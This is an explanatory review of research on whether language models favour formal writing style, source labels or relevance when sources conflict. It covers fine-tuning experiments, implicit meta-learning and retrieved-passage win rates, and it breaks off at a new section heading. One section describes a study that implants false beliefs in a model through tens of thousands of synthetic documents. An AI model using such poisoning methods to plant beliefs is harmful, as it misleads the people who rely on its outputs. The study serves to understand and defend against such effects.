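# How language models weigh writing style when judging whether a source is credible

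## Style, source and content: what is being measured

Large language models (LLMs) are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the web, and many also search the web and write answers from the pages they find. These texts include newspaper articles, scientific papers, forum threads and advertisements, and they often contradict one another. Since about 2024, researchers have tested whether a text's writing style, apart from its content, affects how much weight a model gives it.

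Take one claim about an invented bridge, first as a newspaper might print it and then as a forum user might type it:

> The Harwick footbridge closed on 3 March after inspectors found cracks in two of its cables.

> they shut harwick footbrige on 3 march, inspecters fond cracks in 2 of the cabels

The two versions state the same facts, so a model that sees only one of them will probably give 3 March as the date in either case. But if another text puts the closure on 5 May and the model has to name one date, it may choose 3 March more often when that date appears in newspaper prose than when it appears in a hurried post.

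### Style, source label, relevance and evidence

Real news reports and forum posts differ in far more than spelling. Four of these differences need separate names because a model may respond to one and ignore the rest.

Style covers the features of a text that can change while its factual claims stay the same: spelling, tone, confidence and register. Each of these is a stylistic cue. Register is the variety of language that suits a setting, such as a news report, a clinical note or a forum post. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) tried to change only register by rewriting real celebrity stories as hard news while keeping their core claims.

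A source label, such as the words "Harwick Gazette" above the footbridge sentence, explicitly states who wrote or published a text. Style may hint at a source, but either the misspelt or the tidy sentence could carry the newspaper's name or a username. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, showed models pictures of one article under different newspaper mastheads. They also paired each masthead with a well-sourced and a dubious version of the same facts, so that the label and the evidence could vary independently. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, removed almost all style by putting contradictory facts into plain tables and changing only the named source.

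Relevance is how closely a text bears on the question. A page that opens with "When did the Harwick footbridge close?" is more relevant to that question than council minutes that mention the closure halfway down, but the heading is no reason to trust the date more. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) tested relevance separately from style in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* by adding a line at the top of web pages stating which question the page was about. They compared this with edits to tone and wording, and with a control edit that added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. The control shows how much a model's answers change after a trivial edit.

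Evidence is whatever the text offers in support of its claim, such as a dated inspection report or the name of an engineer. It is not always clearly separate from style. Wan and colleagues count adding scientific references as a change of style, although a genuine reference is also evidence. A model that cannot look up a reference has little means of distinguishing a genuine one from an invented one that only looks like evidence.

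### Where style can act

Style can make a difference at two points, during training and at the moment of answering.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous body of text while a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to reduce the errors. The model uses these parameters to state things later without looking them up. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. If the training texts contain both closure dates for the footbridge, the model may internalise one of them, which means that it treats the date as true when it answers later questions and doesn't merely recite the sentence containing it.

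Pretraining a new model for every experiment would be too expensive, so researchers mostly study the effect of style through fine-tuning. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and wrote contradictory biographies of them in different styles. In their examples, Olivia Hamilton is born in Nanjing in 2012 in the newspaper-style text and in Tokyo in 1878 in the badly spelt one. They fine-tuned a model on both texts and then checked which set of facts it had learned. Because the people are invented, the model could not have learned about them earlier. The fine-tuning texts also gave it no reason to favour either style, so any consistent preference presumably comes from pretraining.

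The second point comes later, in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search system finds documents that match the user's question and places them in the model's input, and the model answers from them without any change to its parameters. Any effect of style here would be on which passage the answer follows, and would last only while that passage stays in the input. Wan and colleagues imitated such a system by running Google searches on contentious questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, and taking the most relevant extract from each page. They left out web addresses, publication dates and page headings, which removed most source labels, although publications' names could remain in the text.

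A model may have a preference at one of these points but not the other. For example, it might absorb facts more readily from formal text in training, yet pay little attention to formality when comparing two retrieved passages.

### What people do

Much of this work draws on research on human readers. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students identical articles under different names. One article, on whether an atomic-powered submarine could yet be built, carried the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in some booklets and the Soviet newspaper Pravda in others. About 94 per cent of students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with about 1 per cent for Pravda.

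Across four such topics, students' opinions moved towards the article's position in 23.0 per cent of cases when the article carried a trusted name and 6.6 per cent when it carried a distrusted one, after subtracting the cases that moved the other way. Yet the students learned about as much from both, averaging 3.36 and 3.26 correct answers on a four-question quiz. Four weeks later the gap in opinion had almost disappeared, because agreement with the trusted sources had dropped and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen. Hovland and Weiss suggested that readers take in the content whoever the author is, but that distrust of the author holds back acceptance until, over time, they stop connecting the content with its author.

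The main comparison rests on only 61 students, and the results varied by topic. For the submarine article, the figures were 36.0 per cent with the trusted source and 0.0 per cent with the distrusted one, but for the article on the future of cinemas, the distrusted gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine. Every article also had a named source, so the experiment cannot show whether trusted names helped or distrusted names hurt. Schuster and colleagues do include unattributed facts in their tests on models. Above all, the 1951 experiment tested source labels, not style, since the wording never changed.

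*How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?* (Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues, 2002) is the usual point of comparison for style. Its 2,684 participants each compared two live websites, chose the more credible one and could explain their choice if they wished. Visual design came up in 46.1 per cent of the 2,440 comments, the tone of the writing in 9.0 per cent and the identity of the site's operator in 8.8 per cent. Remarks on tone were mostly complaints about slang or sensationalism; one participant, for example, marked a site down for using "cops" instead of "police".

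These percentages measure how often people mentioned a feature, not how much it affected their judgment. The study did not vary a site's tone while keeping everything else the same. Participants also had little at stake, since they took part to earn a five-dollar donation for a charity. Comparing the results with models is harder still because a model given only extracted text has no access to the layout, which people mentioned most often.

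### Changing the style and nothing else

If an experimenter collected news reports and forum posts and found that models followed the reports more often, style might not be the reason. The reports might also contain more detail or better evidence. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about research papers, where differences in style come with differences in content and quality. Experimenters can address this with a content-preserving rewrite, a new version of a text that changes its style and is meant to keep its claims and evidence the same. If the rewrite succeeds, any change in the model's response beyond its ordinary run-to-run variation must come from the style.

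It is hard to change a paper's style without changing its content. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had a language model rewrite 504 conference papers to sound more or less confident, under rules that required the same content, length and structure, and grammatical English. The rewrites relied mainly on hedges, words that weaken a claim (may, appears), and boosters, words that strengthen one (clearly, invariably). The researchers illustrate the method on a sentence of their own. In the original, papers with different styles "also differ" in quality; in the confident version they "invariably differ", and in the cautious one they "tend also to differ". Read strictly, the two rewrites make different claims, because a single counterexample would refute the confident version but not the cautious one.

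Automatic checks only partly detect changes in certainty. The confident and cautious versions scored 0.999 and 0.998 out of 1 for similarity of meaning to the originals, so that measure barely registers the change. AlignScore, which measures factual consistency, gave the confident versions 0.965 and the cautious ones 0.895. Removing hedges and boosters raised the cautious score to 0.935, which suggests that much of the shortfall came from the hedging.

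Rewriting a text can also change how certain it sounds, even when nobody intends it. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase scientific findings or rewrite them as news. For the worst model, about 75 per cent of the news versions expressed a different degree of certainty from the original, and most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Such shifts can confound any test of register. If a researcher has a model turn a forum post into a news report and the new version wins more arguments, the cause might be the news register or just the greater certainty.

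Human checks help, but people disagree about whether a rewrite changes only the style. In Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, four language-technology researchers examined rewrites of 282 scientific claims and judged 81.8 per cent of them consistent in meaning with the original. They agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon but often disagreed about which rewrites contained one. Some of the rewrites came from a test that Wu and colleagues designed to isolate the effect of words that language models overuse, in which a model inserted a single word into an otherwise unchanged claim. Even this test may not separate style from meaning completely. In one claim, the model inserted "approximately" before the figure 46.6 per cent, which arguably makes the claim a little weaker.

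*RATE* (2024) offers a correction for the side effects of rewriting. A model that turns the misspelt footbridge post into a news report will also leave traces of its own, perhaps in sentence rhythm or word choice. The method has the model rewrite the news report back into a forum post, then compares the report with that second rewrite instead of the human original. Both texts now contain the model's traces, which should largely cancel out. Li and colleagues avoided rewriting altogether by inserting invented facts into ready-made templates for each style, which gives exact control over the facts but makes the texts rather artificial.

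### Measuring which text wins

The easiest test is to ask a model which text is more credible, but its answer may not reflect how it weighs sources when it has to give the date a footbridge closed. A model can compose a sensible answer from what people have written about trusting newspapers over strangers. Both Wan and colleagues and Schuster and colleagues found that models' answers about credibility can differ from their behaviour. People show a similar gap: in an earlier survey that Fogg and colleagues cite, internet users called features such as a privacy policy vital to a site's credibility, yet fewer than 1 per cent of the comments in the website study mentioned one. The behaviour matters more to somebody using an AI search engine, because it determines the answer they get.

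One of two measures of behaviour that recur in this literature is the win rate, which Wan and colleagues use for retrieved passages. It is the percentage of trials in which the model's answer agrees with a given passage when that passage appears alongside an opposing one. Suppose the question is whether cracked cables closed the Harwick footbridge. The news report supports "yes", and five other passages attribute the closure to repainting. The experimenter pairs the report with each of the five, in both orders, which makes ten trials. If the model answers "yes" in seven, the report's win rate is 70 per cent. If the misspelt version gets six out of ten against the same passages, its win rate is 60 per cent, and the estimated effect of style is ten percentage points. Here a single answer accounts for the whole difference, so real experiments average over many passages. Using both orders guards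 against models that favour a passage for its position. If a model always agreed with the first passage, the report's win rate would be 50 per cent.

Li and colleagues' preference score applies to training. After fine-tuning a model on contradictory facts in two styles, the researchers show it pairs of short test statements, one matching each version, and record which statement the model gives the higher probability. If the model favours the newspaper-style fact in 120 of 200 pairs, the preference score for newspaper style is 60 per cent, where 50 would mean no preference. Each pair counts equally, whether the difference in probability is small or large. The score doesn't measure accuracy, because the researchers made up both facts. A high win rate doesn't show that a passage is right either, particularly on questions such as aspartame and cancer, where the web pages disagree.

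## Experiments on training text: which documents a model comes to believe

The preference score comes from the most direct experiment on style in training. Li and colleagues gave each of their 1,000 invented people two incompatible sets of facts, covering birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject and employer. To compare style A with style B, they put one set into five style A templates and the other into five style B templates. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, five times over on all ten biographies of every person, so each version of a fact appeared 25 times in training.

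The test statements were short and plain, such as one giving Olivia Hamilton's birthday. If a is the statement in a pair that matches style A and b the one that matches style B, the preference score over N pairs is

> Pr(A, B) = (1/N) × Σ 1[p(a) > p(b)]

where p is the probability that the fine-tuned model gives a statement, and the square bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. In the percentages below, 50 means no preference.

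### A modest preference for formal prose

| Comparison (LLaMA-2-7B) | Average | Birth date | Degree subject | Birthplace | Employer | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper over novel | 63.9 | 80.1 | 63.7 | 58.2 | 55.0 | 62.6 |
| Newspaper over social media | 60.7 | 77.6 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 52.5 | 61.3 |
| Scientific report over novel | 61.8 | 75.5 | 62.6 | 53.4 | 60.2 | 57.2 |
| Scientific report over social media | 59.1 | 76.0 | 55.8 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 54.3 |
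| Newspaper over scientific report | 50.3 | 48.3 | 48.5 | 49.1 | 50.3 | 55.5 |
| Social media over novel | 50.2 | 52.9 | 54.7 | 51.4 | 45.8 | 46.2 |
| Good over poor spelling | 59.5 | 74.5 | 48.1 | 66.3 | 54.0 | 54.4 |

On average, the newspaper version of a fact beat the novel version in 63.9 per cent of pairs and the social media version in 60.7 per cent. Scientific reports did about as well as newspapers. The two formal styles tied, as did the two informal ones, which suggests that the model was responding to formality in general rather than to one genre. When Li and colleagues compared ten styles at once, textbooks, newspapers, scientific reports and Wikipedia articles did best. But the effects are modest, and the badly spelt version of a fact still won about two times in five.

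The results also varied widely between types of fact. Good spelling won 74.5 per cent of the pairs about birth dates but only 48.1 per cent of those about degree subjects, slightly below chance. Without birth dates, the average for spelling would fall from 59.5 to 55.7. Li and colleagues do not explain the gap. Birth dates had 67,200 possible values in this data, while each of the other facts had 100.

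Li and colleagues repeated the style comparisons, except the one on spelling, with test statements written in the style of a novel, in which somebody's birthday falls on an "unforgettable day". The average preference for newspapers over novels barely changed, from 63.9 to 64.8, but the score for birth dates fell from 80.1 to 57.0 and the score for degree subjects rose from 63.7 to 83.5. The average therefore seems fairly robust to the wording of the test. The scores for individual facts do not, so they are poor evidence that style matters for dates and hardly at all for degrees. The steady average is also evidence against the idea that a test statement simply favours whichever training text it most resembles.

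Other models showed the same preference to varying degrees. Pythia-6.9B scored 77.3 for newspapers over social media but only 53.3 for good spelling. Li and colleagues translated the templates into Chinese for two Chinese models, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and Baichuan-7B, which scored 57.2 and 60.1 for newspapers over social media and 58.8 each for spelling. Among Pythia research models of different sizes, the preference for newspapers grew with model size. This suggests that the preference is not just a flaw of weak models, although the models in this comparison were all small.

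### Agreement with the rest of the data

Most pretraining text isn't labelled with its source. *The SMeL Test* (2025), which introduces a media literacy test for language models, argues that if models learn to tell sources apart at all, they must therefore do so mainly by surface style. But the argument doesn't explain why they would favour one style over another.

Li and colleagues' consistency-driven feature preference hypothesis is that models favour features of text that tend to accompany agreement with other texts. A newspaper report usually agrees with other texts about the same events, and a novel often doesn't. If a model picks up this regularity in pretraining, it may learn new facts more readily from newspaper prose, even when it has no other information about those facts. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) contains a related idea, that truthful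 writers share recognisable features, perhaps including a formal style, and that models learn to represent such writers as a group.

To test the hypothesis, Li and colleagues needed a cue with no history. They had GPT-4 invent two sets of newspaper names, and they opened each biography with "According to" and a name from one set or the other. The 1,000 people fell into two groups:

- **Evidence group.** Each person had one biography citing a set-A newspaper, a contradictory one citing a set-B newspaper, and several more in neutral wording that supported one side or the other. At a ratio of 9:1, nine neutral biographies agreed with the set-A newspaper for every one that agreed with the set-B newspaper.
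- **Test group.** Each person had only the two contradictory biographies, with nothing to support either.

Li and colleagues computed the preference score on the test group alone, so a model could favour set A only by carrying over what it had learned from the evidence group. With support at 5:5, the score stayed close to 50. As the ratio shifted towards set A, the score rose for all five kinds of fact. At 9:1, the preference kept growing until about the tenth pass through the data.

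Another version of the experiment ruled out the possibility that the model was simply memorising names. Every biography cited the same invented paper, *Global News*, but the volume number was below 1,000 on one side and above 1,000 on the other. The model still came to favour the side with more support, although only the size of the number distinguished the two.

The position of the newspaper's name also mattered. The model came to represent newspaper names from the same set in similar ways when the name came at the start of each biography in training, but not when it came at the end. These models process text from left to right, so a name at the end can't affect how the model processes the facts before it.

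The same method also changed the preference the model had acquired in pretraining. Li and colleagues went back to newspaper and novel styles and again added neutral supporting texts. The preference for newspapers disappeared when both styles had equal support and reversed when novels had nine times as much.

So agreement with other texts can create, erase or reverse a preference during fine-tuning. It is less clear whether such agreement produced the original preference, because a proper test would require pretraining a model on controlled data, which Li and colleagues lacked the resources to do.

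The preference may also arise because formal templates are easier to learn from. In a side experiment without contradictions, LLaMA-2-7B learned facts faster from newspaper and scientific prose and ended up more accurate on multiple-choice questions about them. Either the consistency hypothesis or clearer sentences could explain this result. One novel-style template, for example, begins "Once upon a time" and describes the city of Paris giving birth to Olivia Hamilton, with her name appearing only after the date and place. GPT-4 helped write the templates, and Li and colleagues do not describe matching them for length or word order. But ease of learning can't be the whole explanation, because the preference still followed the supporting texts when the reversal experiment compared the same two styles.

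Documents that agree with each other can also be false. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, in the same format, so that style did not distinguish them. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50 per cent of the probability and all the possible wrong ones together the other 50 per cent. When the errors were random, the largest model in this comparison, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59.0 per cent. When the errors all followed one false rule, it gave the correct solution 48.8 per cent, and so showed no preference for it.

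There were exceptions, such as a false rule of a different kind, with which the correct solution received 55.6 per cent. But in a further test on larger models, of up to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct solution's share fell from 55 to 43 per cent when the errors followed a pattern the model could learn. If this carries over to ordinary text, a community whose members all repeat the same mistake might seem as consistent to a model as one whose members are right.

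### Implicit meta-learning

Li and colleagues mixed the supporting texts and the test biographies in one training run, so it is unclear whether the model first learned which newspapers agreed with other texts and then learned differently from those newspapers. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues separated the two steps in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024, first circulated in 2023).

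The dataset had six questions about each of 4,000 famous people, on matters such as occupation, nationality and date of death. The researchers replaced every name with a meaningless alias, so a question might ask what xyz did, with "queen" as the answer. Separate training texts, called definitions, linked each alias to a name. A definition consisted of a tag, the alias and the name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tag represented a source. It was a random string of six characters, so the model could not have already learned anything about its reliability.

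In the first stage, the researchers fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions and questions together. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers to the questions, while those with the unreliable tag never did. A reliable definition might link the alias xyz to Cleopatra, and the answers would say that xyz was a queen. An unreliable one might link the alias abc to Socrates, while the answers described someone who had lived in the UK. Each tag covered 1,000 people, and the model had to learn from the questions and answers which tag marked accurate definitions.

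In the second stage, they trained the same model on definitions of new aliases for new people, 320 with each tag. This training data contained no questions, and all the definitions were correct, whichever tag they had. Finally, they asked the model about the new aliases.

The model answered better when the definition had carried the reliable tag, a difference that Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe as small but significant. It held over 20 runs, each with a different random seed and new tags, aliases and divisions of the people. The model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, but it used the reliable ones more when answering. Hovland and Weiss's students had treated articles from distrusted sources in much the same way.

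"Meta-learning" means learning how to learn. Here it is implicit because nobody designed the training to produce it. The model treated the tags differently in the second stage because the first stage had changed how it learned. Treating them differently could not reduce its training error, since the second stage contained no questions.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tried less dependable tags. When a tag was right only half the time, it had no effect on the model. When the "reliable" tag was right for 95 per cent of people and the "unreliable" one wrong for 95 per cent, the model relied on the tag more than on the evidence. It internalised the occasional false definition tagged "reliable" more than the occasional true definition tagged "unreliable", although the questions in its training data contradicted the first and supported the second. This result matters most for style because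 real cues such as newspaper prose are never perfectly reliable. A model that has learned such a cue may follow it even where other training text shows it to be wrong.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure how to explain one result. The second stage included another 320 people whose definitions carried a tag that the model had never seen. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on these people than on those with the reliable tag. If it had learned to trust the reliable tag, it should have done worse on the people with the new one. If it had mostly learned to discount the unreliable tag, it should have done about equally well on both groups. When the researchers merged the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

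The basic effect also appeared in several other models, including LLaMA-2-7B, and even in an image-recognition network. It was weak but detectable in a tiny language model trained from scratch on a toy number task, so pretraining on ordinary text isn't necessary. Within the Pythia family, it first became noticeable at about one billion parameters and grew with size, much as Li and colleagues' newspaper preference did. The effect generally appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition, which adds to the doubts about comparing styles through templates that may order their facts differently.

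Each training text shifts a model's parameters slightly in some direction, and a tag may change what the model learns by changing that direction. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured whether the shift from a definition pointed the same way as the shift from questions about the same person. During the first stage, the two shifts became more closely aligned for definitions with the reliable tag than for those with the unreliable one, even for people who would not appear until the second stage. Learning a definition with the reliable tag would then also move the model towards answering the questions correctly.

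The researchers also considered whether the model stores both kinds of definition and retrieves mainly the reliable ones when it answers. With the usual word order, they could not tell from the model's internal activity which tag an alias had originally carried, which makes it unlikely, though not impossible, that the model looks up the tag when it answers. They regard the mechanism as unsettled and tested the effect only on toy data, but they suggest that developers might one day use it to teach models which sources to trust.

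A string of six random characters is very different from a newspaper's style, but if a model can learn to treat that string as a mark of reliability in one round of fine-tuning, it could presumably learn the same about a style that appears in millions of its training documents.

### A null result on credible-looking documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used documents closer to ordinary ones and found a much smaller effect. They studied how to implant false beliefs in a model, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. For each false fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles, academic papers and textbooks. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a model ten times the size of LLaMA-2-7B, on the mixture. They then checked whether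 its answers fitted the false fact, both in direct questions and in tasks where the fact mattered only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven.

In an appendix, they tested whether it helped if the documents looked credible. They had Claude revise the finished documents in four ways while changing as little else as possible:

- replacing the invented people and institutions with well-known, credible ones;
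- replacing them with other believable but invented ones;
- removing all affiliations and other marks of credibility;
- replacing technical language with layman's terms.

Changing the people and institutions made no difference to how strongly the model adopted the false fact, even when the claim came from a famous institution rather than no particular source. The layman's version, however, lowered the model's belief on some of the tests.

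The drop was clearest on a test that gives the model highly technical accounts of the fact, so it may partly reflect a mismatch between plain training text and technical test text. Li and colleagues found little overall effect of such a mismatch, but they tested much shorter statements. Slocum and colleagues also note that this revision was less precise than the others and often made the documents more generic. They could not tell which of these changes weakened the belief.

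Explicit warnings also had little effect. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version listed the false parts. Both versions reduced belief in the most absurd claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. When asked about these documents directly, the models easily recognised them as false, but they apparently did not apply this ability while training on them.

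### Why the results might differ

The experiments by Slocum and colleagues and by Krasheninnikov and colleagues differ in several ways that could explain their conflicting results. A commenter on the forum post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* cites Slocum and colleagues to call a claim based on Krasheninnikov and colleagues slightly out of date.

The most obvious explanation is that Slocum and colleagues' documents all agreed. With 40,000 documents on one side and none on the other, a preference for one style had nothing to decide between. Li and colleagues instead gave the model two conflicting versions of a fact and recorded only which one it favored, so even a slight advantage for newspaper prose could decide a pair. This explanation is incomplete, because the false facts about cakes and gravity did conflict with what the model had learned in pretraining. Li and colleagues also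 found that formal text was easier to learn from even when nothing contradicted it.

The number of documents probably matters too. Li and colleagues' model saw each version of a fact 25 times, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model saw each new definition ten times. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and for the more plausible facts it was already high by 10,000. At 40,000, the model may have believed the facts so strongly that credible names could add little. Consistent with this, the warnings worked only on the absurd claims, which were the hardest to implant. Similarly, Schuster and colleagues found that when models read conflicting information while answering, repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse their preference for a more credible one. Repeating Slocum and colleagues' four revisions with 2,000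 documents per fact would be a simple test of this explanation.

The cues also differed. Three of the four revisions changed names, which work much like source labels, and mostly left the register unchanged. The other revision targeted register, and it was the only one that weakened belief. For style, then, the appendix shows a small, ambiguous effect in the direction Li and colleagues would predict, rather than a null result.

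Slocum and colleagues also gave their model no reason to connect a name with accuracy, whereas the first stage of the experiments with tags provided that kind of evidence. It is no surprise that naming an invented laboratory did not help, since it has no track record. It is more informative that naming famous institutions did not help either, because the model had presumably read about them many times. But unreliable texts cite famous institutions too, so the names alone may not be a good sign that a text agrees with others.

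Model size is a poor explanation, since both earlier groups found stronger effects in larger models. The kind of model is a better candidate. Slocum and colleagues used a model already trained to follow instructions, and they fine-tuned it by training only a small set of added parameters. Either choice could weaken the influence of tendencies learned in pretraining.

Another result from the same appendix supports the idea that agreement matters most. Slocum and colleagues started with a batch of poor documents, some of which contradicted the intended story or contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents more consistent with the story, or having them state the false fact more directly, improved learning substantially. Making them more realistic helped much less. Together, the experiments suggest that style can affect which claim a model believes when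 it has only a few texts and they disagree, but that a model will mostly believe a large body of consistent text regardless of style.

### Filters that sort text before training

Nearly all of these models had already been pretrained. Before pretraining, developers run web text through quality filters, programs that discard pages that seem unsuitable, so the remaining text is not a representative sample of the web. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that one widely used collection, DCLM-Baseline, keeps 2.1 per cent of its original pool after duplicates and low-scoring pages are removed. Many filters score pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia, books or popular web articles, so register affects which pages a model is trained on.

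Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3. The filter learns to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages that were popular on Reddit from random web pages. They applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each effect was modest. For instance, where local house prices were twice as high, the average score was one percentage point higher.

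The filter also responded to wording and topic. Among opinion pieces, using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about five points, while an article wholly about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored some 35 points above one about food. However, Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between about 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual reliability and 7,700 from outlets rated low. Such a filter will let through false stories written in newspaper prose and may discard true forum posts.

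In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) compared how newer filters treat African American Language, the variety of English that many African Americans speak, and the mainstream variety, which the researchers associate with White Americans. Of 16 filters, 13 were more likely to remove texts in African American Language. Such texts made up 0.0009 to 0.18 per cent of the documents in the collections they examined, with the lowest share in a collection that keeps only highly educational pages.

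Those figures depend on a program that identifies the language variety, and it makes many mistakes. When native speakers checked a sample from one collection, they found features of African American Language in only 23.0 per cent of the texts that the program had classified with the most confidence. Many of the misclassified texts were lists of search terms and artists' names. A filter should remove such lists, so part of the gap between the two varieties may come from junk rather than dialect.

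Some more recent filters use an existing language model to rate each document against a written definition of quality, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes. If that model gives formal prose higher ratings, the text it selects could train the same preference into the next model.

Filtering could also explain Li and colleagues' findings in another way, because a model that has read little informal text may be worse at learning from it, however reliable that text is. To distinguish this explanation from the consistency hypothesis, researchers would need to pretrain models on different amounts of informal text while holding constant how much that text agrees with the rest of the data. Adding the informal text would not necessarily ruin the models, since *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found pretraining "surprisingly resilient" to data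 that standard filters would remove.

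## Experiments on retrieved passages that contradict each other

Even if models learn facts more readily from formal prose, they may not favour it when they answer from retrieved passages. Wan and colleagues ran the best-known test of this in 2024, using real web pages that disagreed, and found that style mattered little. The models they tested date from 2023, several generations ago, so the result is mainly of historical interest. It still matters because later researchers have built on it and no one seems to have repeated the full experiment on current models.

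### Contested questions and real web pages

Wan and colleagues had GPT-4 write yes-or-no questions on which sources disagree, such as whether electric cars are green and whether older people need less sleep. They turned each question into a positive and a negative statement, searched Google for both and took up to 20 results for each. Claude Instant and GPT-4 then labeled the answer each page supported, and the researchers kept only the pages on which the two models agreed. For LLaMA-2 Chat, this left 2,208 paragraphs on 238 questions, averaging 365 words per paragraph.

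The researchers also removed paragraphs that the tested model misread. They showed the model each paragraph next to an empty website and dropped the paragraph if the model's answer didn't match the paragraph's label. So when one of the remaining paragraphs lost to a rival, it was probably not because the model had misunderstood which side the paragraph supported.

In the main test, the model saw one paragraph for each answer and had to choose yes or no. As a formula, the win rate of a paragraph p that supports "yes" on question q is

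> WR(p, q) = (1/n) × Σ 1[f(p, p′, q) = yes]

where f is the model's answer and the sum runs over the n opposing paragraphs p′. Wan and colleagues required at least five opponents for each paragraph and tested LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna, WizardLM, Claude Instant and GPT-4.

Before editing any paragraphs, the researchers checked which features of the originals correlated with a high win rate. Readability and variety of vocabulary did not correlate with it. Positive sentiment and perplexity (how hard a text is for a language model to predict) had small effects that varied between models. Similarity to the question strongly predicted win rate for every model except GPT-4, whose results rest on only 38 paragraphs, compared with 242 to 334 for the others.

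### Ten edits and a control

To find out what causes a paragraph to win, Wan and colleagues edited the "yes" paragraphs in ten ways. Claude Instant wrote eight of the edits, and the other two only attached text. The researchers also measured the longest sequence of words that each edited paragraph shared with the question.

| Edit | Intended change | Longest shared sequence (average) |
|---|---|---|
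| Prefix naming the question | Relevance | 6.89 |
| Rewrite to focus on the question | Relevance | 5.08 |
| One sentence making the answer obvious | Relevance | 3.64 |
| Extra sentences with keywords | Relevance | 2.47 |
| Extra information on the general topic | Style | 2.46 |
| Name and phone number of an invented author | Style | 2.41 |
| Scientific references | Style | 2.38 |
| More confident wording | Style | 2.17 |
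| More objective wording | Style | 2.15 |
| More technical language | Style | 1.97 |

The relevance edits raised win rates substantially compared with the control edit ("Thanks for reading!"), and even the simple prefix helped. The style edits either made no difference or lowered win rates. Wan and colleagues concluded that models rely too much on relevance and largely ignore features that people consider important.

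Adding an author's phone number should hardly change a paragraph's overlap with the question, so the 2.41 in the table is probably close to the figure for the original paragraphs. The confident, objective and technical rewrites all scored lower. They may have lost some relevance, which could explain part of their poor results. These differences are small, however, compared with the effect of the prefix.

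Claude Instant's rewrites were also weak by later standards. In one published example, a website calls landlines "probably more secure than a cell phone" and advises readers to use them to check strange requests. The objective version says that landlines "may offer more secure communication" and leaves out the advice. If a model favored an opposing paragraph over this version, the weaker claim could be the reason, rather than the style. The scientific references Claude Instant added are doubtful too, because it had only the paragraph and its training to work from, so a model that ignored them may have been right to do so.

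A more basic limit is that all six style edits were meant to make ordinary web prose more credible, and none added spelling mistakes, slang or a ranting tone. A model could be unaffected by an extra reference and still give less weight to a badly written post, so the experiment doesn't conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that models learned facts less readily from informal text.

### Ratings, instructions and false conflicts

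Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate the credibility of each source from one to five. They gave the models examples of a "one" and a "five" from a collection of human judgments, then averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each. These ratings barely predicted win rates. The paragraphs mostly lacked source labels, so the models had little besides style and content on which to base their ratings.

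In the main test, the prompt told models to use only the information in the two texts. This stopped them from answering from memory, but it may also have made them less likely to use their training to recognize unreliable writing. A search assistant without that instruction might behave differently. It could also give a qualified answer, which the yes-or-no format ruled out.

Following the more relevant page can be the right choice. One question was whether coral snakes live in Africa. According to one page, Old World species do, while another page described only snakes in the southern United States. The dataset treats the pages as contradictory, but they are about different snakes, and the page that mentions Africa is more useful for answering the question.

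In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B the conflicting passages from 100 examples in Wan and colleagues' dataset. The models wrote full answers, which the researchers split into separate claims and checked against every passage. Between 50 and 56 per cent of the claims were supported by some passages and contradicted by others. Asking for balanced answers barely reduced this share. These newer models still often make claims without acknowledging that their sources disagree. Liu and colleagues did not vary style, so their results don't show whether style affects which side a model takes.

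### False passages in six styles

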